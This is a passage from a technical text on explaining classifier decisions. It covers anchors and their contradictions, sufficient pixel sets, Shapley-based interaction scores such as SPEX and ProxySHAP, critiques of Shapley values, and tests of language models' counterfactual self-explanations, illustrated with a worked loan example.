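Ribeiro and colleagues asked 26 students with some training in machine learning to predict what classifiers would do. The students saw ten predictions without explanations, then one explanation, and later a second. The explanations were either anchors or LIME's linear explanations. After each stage, the students predicted the decisions for ten new cases, and they could answer "I don't know". One classifier predicted income, and another predicted whether a released prisoner would be arrested again. A third answered questions about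 two photos, with 20 test questions before and after the explanations. The table shows the results after one explanation.

| Task | Correct when answering: none / LIME / anchor | Cases answered: none / LIME / anchor |
|---|---|---|
| Income | 54.8% / 68.3% / 100% | 79.6% / 89.2% / 43.1% |
| Re-arrest | 83.1% / 98.1% / 97.8% | 63.5% / 55.4% / 24.6% |
| First photo | 61.5% / 57.5% / 93.0% | 39.8% / 71.5% / 31.9% |
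| Second photo | 68.4% / 76.3% / 98.9% | 30.8% / 54.2% / 27.3% |

The students rarely made mistakes with anchors, mainly because they knew when a rule didn't apply. They also took 13 seconds per income prediction, compared with 28.5 with LIME. But they answered far fewer questions. Multiplying the two percentages for the income task gives about 61 correct and 28 wrong answers per 100 cases with LIME, against 43 correct and none wrong with anchors. On the re-arrest task, one LIME explanation was as reliable as an anchor and let students answer more than twice as many cases.

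With a second explanation, accuracy for re-arrest fell to 72.9 percent with LIME but stayed at 95.8 percent with anchors. For income, accuracy with anchors fell to 87.4 percent, slightly below LIME's 89.9 percent. Anchors seem most useful when a wrong prediction is worse than no prediction, though a study of 26 students is weak evidence of how loan applicants would use them.

A single anchor usually explains little of a classifier's overall behavior. In tests with simulated users, the average anchor covered between 1.1 and 28.6 percent of new cases, depending on the classifier and the data. Its precision was between 93.4 and 99.7 percent, so anchors roughly met the precision threshold on new cases too. Choosing anchors that overlap as little as possible increases their combined coverage. For one re-arrest classifier, ten anchors chosen this way covered about half of the cases, compared with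 4.8 percent for an average single anchor.

### Anchors on a classifier whose reasons are known

One way to check an explanation method is to apply it to a classifier whose decisions are already easy to understand. Lopardo, Precioso and Garreau (2023) did this in *Understanding Post-hoc Explainers* with linear text classifiers, which add up a weight for each word and return "positive" if the total is above zero.

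They studied the sampling procedure in the released software, which differs from the one in the 2018 paper. The paper replaces words outside the rule with similar words of the same part of speech. By default, the software replaces each of these words with probability one half, using a placeholder outside the classifier's vocabulary. For these classifiers, this is the same as deleting the word.

For example, suppose a short review contains "great" with a weight of 3, "nice" with 1 and "slow" with −2. If the rule keeps "great", the four equally likely versions of the review have totals of 3, 4, 1 and 2, which are all positive, so the precision is 1. Keeping "nice" gives totals of 1, 4, −1 and 2, for a precision of 0.75. Keeping "slow" gives a precision of only 0.5, so the anchor is "great".

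Longer texts have too many versions to list, but their totals roughly follow a normal distribution. Let word j appear m_j times in the text and a_j times in the rule. The classifier multiplies each occurrence by a coefficient λ_j and by v_j, which is larger for words that are rare in the training texts. With a constant λ₀, the average total M and its standard deviation S are

M = λ₀ + ½ Σ λ_j v_j (m_j + a_j)

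S = √(¼ Σ λ_j² v_j² (m_j − a_j))

The precision is then approximately Φ(M/S), where Φ(t) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below t. Adding a word with a large positive weight to the rule raises the average and removes a source of variation. Lopardo and colleagues used this approximation to prove that, under mild conditions, an exhaustive version of the search includes only words that support the decision, starting with those that have the largest product λ_j v_j.

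The actual software doesn't search exhaustively. When a decision is easy, many rules pass the threshold and the program picks one at random, so two runs on the same review can return different anchors. This is why, in tests on three sets of reviews, the anchors' overlap with the highest-weighted words differed between easy and hard cases.

The proof is a useful sanity check, but it covers linear classifiers of single words, where combinations matter least. Such a classifier scores "not bad" by adding its scores for "not" and "bad", so the proof doesn't show that anchors reliably find interactions between words.

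### Anchors that contradict each other

If the classifier is small enough, a solver can check an anchor directly by looking for an exception. For the rule "no guarantor", it would return the exception (1,1,0). Ignatiev, Narodytska and Marques-Silva audited anchors with solvers in 2019.

Contradictions between anchors can reveal errors even without a description of the classifier. If A's anchor is "no guarantor means refusal" and his neighbour's is "steady income and clean record mean approval", both rules apply to the neighbour, who has no guarantor. The classifier gives her only one decision, so at least one must be false for her.

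Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledged that anchors could conflict but considered it unlikely, because each anchor has high precision and their selection method favours rules with little overlap. *On Trustworthy Rule-Based Models and Explanations* (Siala, Planes and Marques-Silva, 2025) tested this by repeating the original experiments on income, re-arrest and loan data, using four kinds of classifier on each dataset. The study generated anchors for all validation cases, then used a solver to check whether any input could satisfy two rules with different predictions.

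Contradictions appeared in all twelve experiments, affecting between 0.25 and 9.38 percent of the pairs of rules with different predictions. For the neural network that predicted income, 3,212 pairs conflicted. These figures cover all logically possible inputs, including some that may never occur, and all the anchors rather than a selection with little overlap, so they don't measure how often a user would meet a contradiction. They do show that people shouldn't treat a collection of anchors as a consistent set of rules.

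The loan data don't fit well with Siala and colleagues' suggestion that more accurate classifiers produce fewer conflicting anchors. Logistic regression and a random forest were almost equally accurate, at 83.5 and 83.6 percent, but their conflict rates were 9.38 and 1.18 percent. The neural network was the least accurate, at 82.5 percent, and had the lowest conflict rate, at 1.07 percent. The breadth of the rules may matter more than accuracy. Logistic regression needed only 50 different anchors, while the random forest needed 278, and broad rules have more chances to overlap.

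### Reusing earlier rules

The time sampling takes has become a bigger problem as classifiers have grown. Yu, Liu and Zhang (2026), in *MAnchors*, measured an average of 513 seconds to find an anchor for one short review when the classifier was Llama 3, a language model with 8 billion parameters. For a small neural network that predicts income, finding an anchor took 0.23 seconds.

Their method stores a half-finished rule with a precision of about 0.8 from each search and reuses it for similar inputs. Suppose the stored rule for one film review is "best", and the new text calls someone "nice". The program first replaces each word in the stored rule with the most similar word in the new text, which turns "best" into "nice". It then adds conditions in the usual way until precision reaches 0.95. If no stored input is similar enough, it runs the ordinary search and stores the new half-finished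 rule.

For Llama 3, this made the method 8.7 times faster, with an average time of 59 seconds, and reduced the number of samples by 87 percent. For classifiers that weren't language models, the method was only 1.7 to 2.1 times faster, because queries to them were already fast. Precision stayed almost the same, but the average anchor for Llama 3 grew from 4.3 to 5.4 conditions and its coverage fell from 0.10 to 0.09. A borrowed condition that doesn't suit the new text stays in the rule, and the program has to add others to compensate. Accepting longer rules for speed is reasonable when explaining thousands of decisions, but less so when someone wants the shortest explanation of a single decision.

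### Finding the pixels that are enough

For images, Anchors divides the picture into patches of similar pixels, keeps some and covers the rest with parts of another picture. *Nothing Else Matters* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) used an early version to explain a photo of a zebra. The patches in the anchor were enough for the classifier to predict "zebra" about 95 percent of the time, although they included neither the head nor all four legs.

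Kelly and Chockler (2025), in *Sufficient, Necessary and Complete Causal Explanations in Image Classification*, work with individual pixels and usually cover the rest with black. This replaces the many random alterations with one fixed mask. They define three kinds of pixel set:

- A sufficient set is a minimal set that produces the original class when everything else is masked.
- A necessary set is a minimal set whose masking changes the class when everything else stays visible.
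- A complete set is a minimal set that passes both tests.

The loan classifier can illustrate the definitions if "masked" means set to 0. The table is for the applicant who has all three features.

| Set | Decision with only this set visible | Decision with only this set masked | Kind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guarantor | approve | approve | sufficient |
| Income and record | approve | approve | sufficient |
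| Income and guarantor | approve | refuse | necessary and complete |
| Record and guarantor | approve | refuse | necessary and complete |

A guarantor alone is enough for approval, but removing the guarantor changes nothing because income and record together still secure the loan. To reverse the decision, the mask has to remove the guarantor and either income or record. The reader therefore learns more from a complete set than from a sufficient one. Applicant A's sufficient set is empty because his features are already all 0.

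Like a pertinent positive, a sufficient pixel set only has to produce the classification against one background. Kelly and Chockler give the example of a ladybug photo. The classifier labeled a small set of its pixels on a black background "ladybug", but when 10 or 20 more pixels were revealed (the paper gives both numbers), the label changed to "eft", a young newt. The full photo was labeled "ladybug" again. So pixels that are sufficient by themselves may not be sufficient when more of the same image is revealed.

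### Masking an image step by step

Finding these sets exactly is intractable for large images, so Kelly and Chockler approximate them with a program called ReX. It divides the image into four parts and tests every combination of masked and visible parts. Parts that often appear in combinations that keep the original class get a higher responsibility score. ReX then divides the successful parts further and repeats the process. It starts again several times with different random divisions to produce a ranking of the pixels.

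The program next builds two images at once. It adds pixels to a black image in order of rank and masks the same pixels in a copy of the original. It stops when the classifier assigns the original class to the first image with enough confidence and a different class to the second. The added pixels form an approximately complete set. They may include unnecessary pixels, because the program never tests whether it can remove any.

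The content left in the second image can also be informative. For a photo of a colobus monkey, masking the complete set, which included the muzzle, changed the class to "guenon", another monkey. The classifier apparently used the muzzle to tell the two apart. The foil came from classifying the rest of the image, so nobody had to choose it.

A sufficient set can preserve a classifier's decision without preserving its confidence. One network classified a photo of a washbasin with a confidence of 0.6. It gave the sufficient set the same class with a confidence of only 0.04, while its confidence for the complete set was 0.757. Kelly and Chockler call the extra pixels needed to restore the original confidence "adjustment pixels". In this case, they lowered the confidence from 0.757 to 0.6, and the program had to reveal 82 percent of the photo to get there.

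Across three networks and three photo collections, the sufficient sets contained about 4 percent of an image on average, but matching the original confidence took about 53 percent. The small set alone would show a reader what can trigger the class, but not what made the classifier as confident as it was.

Kelly and Chockler also tried pixel rankings from other methods. LIME's sufficient sets averaged 14 percent of the image. Grad-CAM needed about 5 percent on ResNet50, a convolutional network, but about 60 percent on Swin, a vision transformer. This fits Grad-CAM's poor results on transformers in the earlier tests of heat maps. A smaller set means the ranking puts the pixels that trigger the class nearer the top. It doesn't necessarily make the explanation easier to understand, and Kelly and Chockler don't claim it does. All the sets depend on how the network classifies partly black images,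 which are unlike the photos it normally processes.

### Using pixel sets to alter medical scans

Masking is a poor way to explain why a classifier found no tumour, because there is no tumour to uncover. *Generating Medical Image Counterfactuals using Causal Explanations* (Kelly, Yaacov and colleagues, 2026) therefore uses pixel sets from positive scans to alter negative ones.

Given a negative scan, the program first finds the most similar scan that the classifier labels as diseased, and looks up the pixels that were sufficient or complete for that label. It then picks a small rectangle in the negative scan, by default where the other scan's explanation was centred, and gradually shifts the pixel values inside it towards those of the diseased scan. After each step it queries the classifier. If the label doesn't change, the program tries a larger rectangle, and it abandons any change that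 would make the scan too different from the original. A clinician can also choose the location, for example to test whether changing a particular structure would affect the classifier's output.

The method takes every new pixel value from an image that the classifier has already labelled as diseased. Most earlier methods instead redraw the scan with a generative model, which makes it hard to tell whether a change reflects the classifier or what the generator has learned about tumours. Kelly and colleagues tested the method on 560 brain scans and 277 photos of skin lesions that classifiers had labelled negative. They report that it changed the predictions while staying closer to the originals than generative methods did, partly because the program makes small local changes and stops as soon as the label changes.

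The altered scans are for checking the classifier, and they needn't look like a real disease. In one example, the classifier missed a tumour that a human had marked, and a small change to the scan changed its output to "tumour". If a patch that no doctor would call a tumour has the same effect, the developer has found a weakness in the classifier, but a clinician has learned nothing about the patient.

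## Measuring how features act together

A sufficient combination identifies features that together determine the decision, but not how much each one matters or whether two of them are redundant with each other. Interaction scores quantify both. Most build on the Shapley value, which the mathematician Lloyd Shapley proposed in 1953 for dividing the proceeds of a joint venture among its members.

### Dividing the decision among single features

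For a classifier, the members are the features and the proceeds are the output. The method requires a payoff v(S) for every group S of features. This payoff is the output when the features in S have their actual values and the others take their values from a baseline, a reference input chosen for comparison.

Suppose the baseline for applicant A is an applicant with all three features, (1,1,1), and the payoff is 1 for a refusal and 0 for an approval.

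| Features with A's values | Input | Payoff |
|---|---|---|
| None | (1,1,1) | 0 |
| Income | (0,1,1) | 0 |
| Record | (1,0,1) | 0 |
| Guarantor | (1,1,0) | 0 |
| Income and record | (0,0,1) | 0 |
| Income and guarantor | (0,1,0) | 1 |
| Record and guarantor | (1,0,0) | 1 |
| All three | (0,0,0) | 1 |

Now turn the baseline applicant into A by taking away one feature at a time. There are six possible orders, and in each of them exactly one step turns the approval into a refusal. That step is the loss of the guarantor in four orders, the loss of the income in one and the loss of the clean record in one. The Shapley values are therefore 2/3 for the guarantor and 1/6 each for income and record. With n features, the general formula is

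φ_i = Σ [|S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n!] · (v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S))

where the sum runs over all groups S that don't contain feature i. The factor in square brackets is the share of orders in which exactly the features in S come before i. The scores always add up to the difference between the full payoff and the baseline payoff, which is 1 here.

Shapley values improve on changing one of A's features at a time, which gave income and record a score of zero. But they still don't show that the missing income and the bad record are alternatives. The values would be the same if the missing features independently added 1/6, 1/6 and 2/3 to the chance of refusal.

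Exact Shapley values for n features require 2ⁿ payoffs, which is more than a million for 20 features. SHAP, the best-known tool of this kind, estimates these values from a sample of feature groups.

### What a group adds beyond its parts

The discrete derivative compares the effect of adding two features together with the sum of their separate effects. If the features in T already have their actual values, the derivative for features i and j is

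Δ_ij v(T) = v(T ∪ {i, j}) − v(T ∪ {i}) − v(T ∪ {j}) + v(T)

For A's income and record, the derivative is 0 when there is a guarantor, because the bank approves the applicant regardless of the other two features. Without a guarantor, it is −1. Losing either feature alone then causes a refusal, so the separate effects add up to 2, but losing both causes only one refusal. For larger groups, the derivative adds and subtracts the payoffs of all the subgroups in the same alternating way.

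The Möbius coefficient m(S) is the derivative when T is empty. It measures what the group adds to the payoff beyond what its subgroups add, so the payoff of any group is the sum of its own coefficient and those of all its subgroups. A's only nonzero coefficients are 1 for income with guarantor, 1 for record with guarantor, and −1 for all three features together. The two pairs are A's sufficient combinations. A meets both, so the −1 keeps the refusal from being counted twice.

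The Shapley value divides each group's coefficient equally among its members. Income gets half of its pair's coefficient of 1 and a third of the three-feature group's −1, for a total of 1/6. In *INSTASHAP*, Enouen and Liu (2025) recommend this definition to newcomers as the more intuitive one. A feature's share of a positive interaction can cancel its share of a negative one, so its single score can hide both.

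### Three ways to score a pair

There are as many Möbius coefficients as groups, so an explanation usually reports scores only up to some maximum size, most often pairs. It then has to do something with the coefficients of larger groups. For A, that means the −1 for all three features. The three best-known interaction indices handle it differently:

- The Shapley interaction index averages the discrete derivative over the other features. This adds to each pair a share of every larger group that contains it, and each of A's pairs gets half of the −1.
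- The Shapley-Taylor index leaves single features with their own Möbius coefficients and divides each larger group's coefficient equally among its pairs. Each of A's pairs gets a third of the −1.
- Faith-Shap picks the scores for single features and pairs that best reproduce the payoffs of all the groups, by weighted least squares. They must reproduce the empty and the full group exactly.

| Group | Möbius | Shapley interaction | Shapley-Taylor | Faith-Shap |
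|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 0 | 1/6 | 0 | 1/6 |
| Record | 0 | 1/6 | 0 | 1/6 |
| Guarantor | 0 | 2/3 | 0 | 1/6 |
| Income and record | 0 | −1/2 | −1/3 | −1/2 |
| Income and guarantor | 1 | 1/2 | 2/3 | 1/2 |
| Record and guarantor | 1 | 1/2 | 2/3 | 1/2 |
| All three | −1 | | | |
| Sum | 1 | 3/2 | 1 | 1 |

All three indices show A that the missing guarantor causes the refusal together with the missing income or the bad record, and that those two partly replace each other. A could not see this from the single scores.

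The indices share some axioms. They are linear, so the scores for a sum of two payoffs are the sums of the scores for each payoff. They give equal scores to features that play equal roles, and zero to a feature that never changes the payoff. They differ in the properties below, which follow from the formulas in *SPEX* (Kang, Butler and colleagues, 2025).

| Property, with pairs or larger groups included | Shapley interaction | Shapley-Taylor | Faith-Shap |
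|---|---|---|---|
| All scores add up to the total payoff | no | yes | yes |
| Single-feature scores are the Shapley values | yes | no | no |
| Below the maximum size, larger groups don't affect the scores | no | yes | no |
| Raising the maximum size leaves existing scores unchanged | yes | no | no |
| Scores give the best fit to the payoffs | no | no | yes |

*Proxy-Based Approximation of Shapley and Banzhaf Interactions* (Thies, Baniecki and colleagues, 2026) lists further axioms for a family of indices that includes the Shapley interaction index. Under one of them, if a group of features has an effect only when all its members are present, and that effect is the same whichever other features are present, the group's score equals that effect. Under two others, a score cannot be negative if the corresponding derivatives are never negative.

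The fit matters if someone wants to use the scores to predict what the classifier would do. Adding up the scores inside each of A's six intermediate groups predicts that group's payoff. The squared errors total 2/3 with the Shapley values alone, 1/3 with Shapley-Taylor, and 1/6 with Faith-Shap, whose predictions are off by exactly 1/6 for every group. Shapley-Taylor is probably the easiest to explain in a letter to A, though, because it gives all the credit to the two pairs and then deducts their overlap.

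### The baseline is part of the question

A's scores depend on whom the bank compares him with. His neighbour in row (1,1,0) has no guarantor either, so the guarantor scores 0 when the neighbour is the baseline. Income and record score 1/2 each, and their interaction is −1. These scores explain why the bank refused A but approved the neighbour. With an applicant like A as the baseline, every score would be zero.

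A program can average over many inputs instead of using a single baseline. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, distinguish two ways to do this. The marginal method draws the missing values without regard to the known values, while the conditional method draws them from cases that share the known values. The two methods agree only if the features are independent, so they can give different scores for the same decision.

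If all eight rows of the loan table are equally common, a group's payoff is the precision of the matching rule in the earlier table of anchors. A's single scores are then 1/12 for income, 1/12 for the record and 11/24 for the guarantor. They add up to 5/8 because the bank refuses 3/8 of all applicants anyway. The Shapley interaction between income and record also weakens from −1/2 to −3/16, so a score can't be interpreted without its baseline.

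### Finding a few interactions among a thousand words

A 100-word text contains 4,950 pairs of words and more than 75 million groups of five. Methods that list every group up to a given size become impractical beyond about 20 inputs when they include larger groups. Kang and colleagues' method, SPEX, avoids this problem by using sparsity, the observation that only a few groups have much effect on a language model's output.

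SPEX masks parts of the text and records the output for each mask. It doesn't estimate Möbius coefficients directly, because small random variations in the output can grow large when many payoffs are added and subtracted. It uses the Fourier transform instead:

f(m) = Σ (−1)^(number of features in both m and k) · F(k)

Here m is the set of masked features, f(m) is the output and the sum runs over all groups k. The coefficient F(k) measures how much the output depends on whether the mask hides an even or an odd number of the features in k. Noise in the outputs causes only small errors in these coefficients, and simple formulas convert them into any of the indices above.

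The search works like finding a few loud voices in a crowd:

1. SPEX chooses masks in a pattern that sorts all the coefficients into 2ᵇ bins, where b is a setting, and adds up the coefficients in each bin. If few coefficients are large, most bins contain at most one large one.
2. It repeats the queries with shifted masks, which switch certain features between masked and unmasked. A shift changes the sign of a bin's total if it switches an odd number of the dominant group's members, so the pattern of signs identifies the group.
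3. It subtracts the coefficients it has found from the other bins they fall into, which may expose further ones, and continues until it finds no more.

Shifting one feature at a time would reveal which features belong to each group, but it would require one shift per feature. SPEX instead takes its shifts from an error-correcting code, which lets a receiver reconstruct a message from a noisy signal. With these shifts, the number needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of features.

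At the highest setting, SPEX made 16,128 queries for texts with 8 to 11 inputs and 43,008 for texts with 974 to 1,992. The method is only useful for long inputs, because a program could try all 16,384 possible masks of a 14-word text. Kang and colleagues measured accuracy by R², the share of the variation in the outputs for random masks that the scores reproduce. An R² of 1 means the scores predict the outputs perfectly, and a negative R² means they do worse than always predicting the average output.

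| Task and number of inputs | SPEX | LIME | SHAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews, 8–15 words | 1.00 | 0.83 | 0.62 |
| Film reviews, 32–63 words | 0.93 | 0.67 | −0.25 |
| Film reviews, 256–511 words | 0.76 | 0.62 | −6.77 |
| Film reviews, 1,024–2,047 words | 0.71 | 0.59 | −17.31 |
| Questions on several articles, 64–127 sentences | 0.63 | 0.53 | −0.31 |
| Questions on one passage, 512–1,023 words | 0.55 | 0.46 | −0.23 |

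The comparison is unfair to SHAP because its scores only have to add up to the full output. LIME is a better baseline, and SPEX's advantage over it shrinks as the texts get longer. When listing all pairs was still feasible, the best method that did so sometimes matched SPEX. For questions with 32 to 63 sentences, the best such method scored 0.59 and SPEX scored 0.57. For the longest reviews, SPEX used only about 82 coefficients on average.

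In one test, GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, had to decide whether to pull a lever in a modified trolley problem where the trolley was already heading away from the five people. It answered wrongly 92.1 percent of the time. SHAP attributed the errors to the two occurrences of "trolley". SPEX detected a negative interaction between those two occurrences and the words "pulling" and "lever", which suggests that the model was responding to the familiar version of the puzzle.

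Llama 3.2, a model with 3 billion parameters, was right only 11.8 percent of the time. SPEX gave negative scores to many words in a remark about the reader not having stretched yet, although the remark was another reason to leave the lever alone. Removing the remark raised the model's accuracy to 20.8 percent. This is better evidence than the plausible explanation for GPT-4o mini, because it tests the scores by changing the input.

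### Training decision trees to imitate the model

Tens of thousands of queries per explanation take a lot of compute when every query runs a large language model. *ProxySPEX* (Butler, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) reduces the number by using a second regularity, the hierarchy among interactions. In its tests on film reviews and image captions, when a group of features had a large coefficient, its subgroups usually did too. On average, more than 80 percent of the groups formed by dropping one feature from a high-ranking group also ranked high.

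Decision trees learn this kind of structure well because they add one feature at a time to a path. ProxySPEX therefore queries the model on randomly masked inputs and trains an ensemble of trees to predict the outputs. It then calculates the trees' Fourier coefficients without querying the model again and keeps the largest. About 200 coefficients were enough to preserve the accuracy of the full set.

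ProxySPEX matched SPEX's accuracy with about a tenth of the queries in tests on a film-review classifier and an image-captioning model. It was only about 3 times as fast as SPEX on the classifier and 5 times as fast on the captioning model. On four datasets with between 60 and 512 inputs, it reproduced the models' outputs roughly 15 to 25 percent better than a linear model without interactions.

Butler and colleagues acknowledge that the method does worse when interactions aren't hierarchical. Suppose a classifier outputs "yes" exactly when two yes-or-no features match. Neither feature alone helps predict the output, so a tree that grows one split at a time gains nothing by splitting on either first. Whether interactions are hierarchical also depends on how one measures them, as the loan classifier shows. A's two pairs of features have Möbius coefficients of 1 although the individual features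 in them have coefficients of 0, but all eight of his Fourier coefficients are nonzero.

ProxySPEX also has a more basic limitation, which is that its scores describe the trees. If the trees imitate the model badly, exact calculations on them don't help. The method that Thies and colleagues published in May 2026, ProxySHAP, addresses this by splitting the score into two parts:

score for the model = score for the trees + score for the difference between the model and the trees

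This is always true because the indices are linear. ProxySHAP calculates the first part exactly. Each leaf of a tree applies only if certain features are present and certain others are masked. The interactions of such a rule have a closed formula, so the program adds up the interactions from all the leaves. This avoids the exponential growth with tree depth that can occur in ProxySPEX. The program then estimates the second part from the queries it has already made.

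The correction's random error grows quickly with the number of features and the size of the groups, so for large inputs it can add more error than it removes. Thies and colleagues recommend it mainly for fewer than 30 features. With n features and groups of up to k, larger inputs need far more than nᵏ⁻¹ queries. In a test on CLIP, a model that matches images with text, the correction made the program about 10 times slower without improving the scores. Each example in that test had about 60 to 72 inputs.

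Across 54 datasets of tables, images, text and graphs, ProxySHAP generally had the lowest errors with both few and many queries, often by several orders of magnitude. It also worked with more than 1,000 features. The researchers could only get the true scores by trying every group for up to 25 features. For larger tables, they calculated the true scores from tree ensembles, which may favour ProxySHAP because it uses trees to imitate models. They acknowledge this and report that the advantage also held for other kinds of model.

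### High scores for features that don't matter

Marques-Silva (2023), in *Disproving XAI Myths with Formal Methods*, summarises a critique of Shapley values that he developed with Huang. They call a feature relevant to a decision if it belongs to at least one sufficient combination, and irrelevant otherwise. They show that even exactly calculated Shapley values can give an irrelevant feature a higher score than a relevant one.

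One of his examples is a classifier with four yes-or-no features that returns 1 for the inputs (0,1,1,1), (1,0,1,1) and (1,1,0,1), and 0 for the other thirteen, including (1,1,1,1). Changing any one of the first three features of (1,1,1,1) would reverse the decision, but changing the fourth would not. The first three features are the only sufficient combination, so the fourth is irrelevant.

If the payoff is the average output over all inputs that share the known values, each of the first three features scores −0.120, and the irrelevant fourth feature scores 0.172, the largest in absolute value. The fourth scores high because all three inputs with an output of 1 have a 1 for that feature, so learning that value alone doubles the expected output from 3/16 to 3/8. The fourth feature makes no difference once the first three are known, but the Shapley value averages over both situations.

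In another example, the input (0,0,1,1) has two sufficient combinations of features, {1, 2} and {2, 4}. The relevant feature 4 gets a score of exactly 0, while the irrelevant feature 3 gets 0.083.

Applicant B has a mild form of the same problem. Her steady income is irrelevant to her refusal, but if all eight rows are equally common, it scores −1/12, while her record scores 7/24 and the missing guarantor scores 10/24. If the baseline is instead an applicant who has everything, her income scores zero because it matches the baseline's. But changing the baseline does not always help. In the four-feature example, an all-zeros baseline makes the problem worse, giving 1/4 to the irrelevant feature and −1/12 to each of the others.

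The examples prove that nobody should read a Shapley ranking as a list of the features that decided the case. They don't show how often the order is wrong for trained classifiers. The score of 0.172 correctly measures how much the feature's value changes the expected output, averaged over what else one might know, but applicants and loan officers rarely ask about that.

### Replies and repaired scores

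Enouen and Liu attribute the failures to interactions between features. They prove that Shapley values can settle every hypothesis about a model's features only if the features don't interact. This supports using Shapley values for simple models, but the critique still holds for the rest. Faith-Shap's scores for groups of up to k features are likewise fully reliable only if no larger group interacts.

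A developer can check whether to trust Shapley values by training an additive model, which adds up a separate curve for each feature, on the same data as the original model. If the additive model is as accurate as the original, Enouen and Liu consider Shapley values generally trustworthy for that dataset. Additive models often pass this test on tabular data but are much less accurate than the original models on images and language, where people also use Shapley values.

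The additive model in this test should match the output that the explanation uses as its payoff, not just the final decisions. Otherwise the test can miss interactions, as the loan classifier shows. An additive score that gives applicants one point for income, one for a clean record and two for a guarantor reproduces all eight decisions if it approves anyone with at least two points. The classifier would therefore pass the test with perfect accuracy. Yet A's refusal depends on interactions, because the cut-off at two makes the features interact in the decision even though they don't interact in the score.

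Another reply is to use a different score. *Anytime Approximate Formal Feature Attribution* (Yu, Farr and colleagues, 2023) studies formal feature attribution, which scores a feature by the share of a decision's sufficient combinations that contain it. A's guarantor scores 1, and income and record score 1/2 each. Irrelevant features always score 0, and relevant ones always score more. In the four-feature example with a single sufficient combination, the scores are 1, 1, 1 and 0.

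The drawback is that the calculation is difficult. Yu and colleagues prove that it is #P-hard, meaning it is at least as hard as counting the solutions of any puzzle whose solutions are easy to check. This holds even when all the change sets are given and each has only two features. In that case, each feature can be drawn as a dot and each change set as a line between two dots. A sufficient combination is then a minimal set of dots that touches every line, and counting such sets is known to be hard.

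Their program therefore produces an estimate that improves the longer the program runs. It first searches for change sets, because the failed attempts yield widely differing sufficient combinations, which quickly give a good estimate. When these become rare, it searches for sufficient combinations directly.

Another option is to keep the Shapley formula but change the payoff to 1 if the group's values guarantee the decision and 0 if they don't. An irrelevant feature then scores zero, because adding it never completes a guarantee, and a relevant feature always gets a positive score. In the four-feature example, the scores become 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 and 0. A's scores stay at 1/6, 1/6 and 2/3, because the loan classifier is monotonic and an applicant with everything else is the hardest one to refuse. The same payoff also works for interactions, so A's pairs keep their scores too. The method requires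 a proof for every group, which rules it out for large neural networks.

### Making an interaction contrastive

As with single features, an interaction becomes contrastive when the payoff is the fact's score minus the foil's score. Because the indices are linear, a group's interaction for "P rather than Q" is its interaction for P minus its interaction for Q.

The earlier linear classifier had no interactions. Suppose we add two, so that features a and b together add an extra 2 points to each of P and Q, and b and c together add an extra 1 point to Q. With all three features present, the totals are 6 for P, 5.5 for Q and 1.5 for R. The baseline has none of these features.

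| Pair | Interaction for P | P rather than Q | P rather than R |
|---|---|---|---|
| a and b | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| b and c | 0 | −1 | 0 |

An explanation of P alone would report the pair a and b, which does not affect P's narrow lead over Q, and would miss the pair b and c, which nearly made the classifier choose Q. For A's loan, a payoff of refusal minus approval would only double every score.

Kang and colleagues used a payoff of this kind for the trolley problem: the log-probability of "True" minus that of "False", which equals the difference between their scores. To find out which training images had influenced an image classifier's prediction, Butler and colleagues used the correct class's score minus the highest score among the other classes. The foil in that payoff can change from one query to the next, because a different class may have that highest score. The resulting interactions explain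 why the correct class scored above all the others, so a user who asked about Q needs a payoff that subtracts Q's score in every query.

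## Asking a language model to explain its own classification

A self-explanation is a language model's explanation of its own decision. Getting one takes a single query, while SPEX needs thousands to explain one decision. A self-explanation is written in ordinary sentences and requires no access to the model's weights, but it may be plausible without being faithful.

A counterfactual self-explanation is easier to check than most because it predicts what the model will do. Suppose a model classifies a 60-year-old man with a systolic blood pressure of 135 as being at high risk of heart disease, and explains that it would have answered "low risk" if the pressure had been 110. A doctor can test this explanation by changing the pressure to 110 and asking the model again.

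### Testing an edit in a new conversation

The test has three steps:

1. Give the model the input and record its label, which is the fact.
2. Name a foil and ask the model to edit the input so that it would have given that label instead.
3. Submit the edited input in a new conversation and record the label.

The edit is valid if the third step returns the foil. In the old conversation, the model would still see which answer its edit was supposed to produce. *Can LLMs Explain Themselves Counterfactually?* (Dehghanighobadi, Fischer and Zafar, 2025) measured how much this matters, using six datasets and seven open models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. In one example, a model correctly calculated that a box of sweets weighed 16 pounds. The researchers asked it to revise the problem so that the answer would be 25. It changed one amount from 2 pounds to 3, which makes the correct answer 22. When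 they gave it the revised problem, it answered 26.

On school mathematics problems like this one, a simple request for an edit gave no model more than 13 percent valid edits when they were checked in a new conversation. When the earlier exchange stayed in the context, validity rose from 0 to 86 percent for a 24-billion-parameter Mistral model and from 6 to 85 percent for a 27-billion-parameter Gemma model, apparently because the models were repeating the target number. On film reviews, keeping the earlier exchange lowered a DeepSeek model's validity from 92 to 54 percent. A check in the same conversation can therefore make validity look too high or too low.

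### Edits that go too far or not far enough

A valid edit can still explain very little. Suppose a language model decided loans by the bank's rule and proposed giving applicant A a steady income, a clean record and a guarantor. The edit would be valid, but A would learn only that the bank approves people who have all three. A smaller edit that gave A only a clean record would be invalid.

To measure how much an edit overshoots, someone has to find the nearest input with the other label. This is impossible for free text, because there are too many texts to try. Mayne, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries*, avoided the problem by using inputs with so few features that a model could classify every possible combination. They built three datasets:

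- Income: from a person's age and education, the model says whether the person earns more than $50,000 (1,920 combinations).
- House prices: from the area and the number of bedrooms, bathrooms and floors, it says whether a house costs more than $1.5 million (1,600 combinations).
- Heart disease: from age, sex, blood pressure and cholesterol, it says whether a patient has the disease (1,936 combinations).

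A model's answers to all the combinations form a table like the loan classifier's, so the researchers could look up any edit the model proposed. The answers didn't have to be right about real houses or patients, because the edits were supposed to explain the model's own decisions.

The distance between two inputs is the average change per feature, as a share of that feature's range. If there are p features and x* is the nearest input that the model labels differently, then

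d(x, x′) = (1/p) Σ |x_k − x′_k| / range_k

excess distance = d(x, x′) − d(x, x*)

For A, adding a guarantor changes one feature out of three, a distance of 1/3. Changing all three features gives a distance of 1, so the excess is 2/3. Changing income and record together gives an excess of 1/3, because the measure counts only the smallest change overall as minimal.

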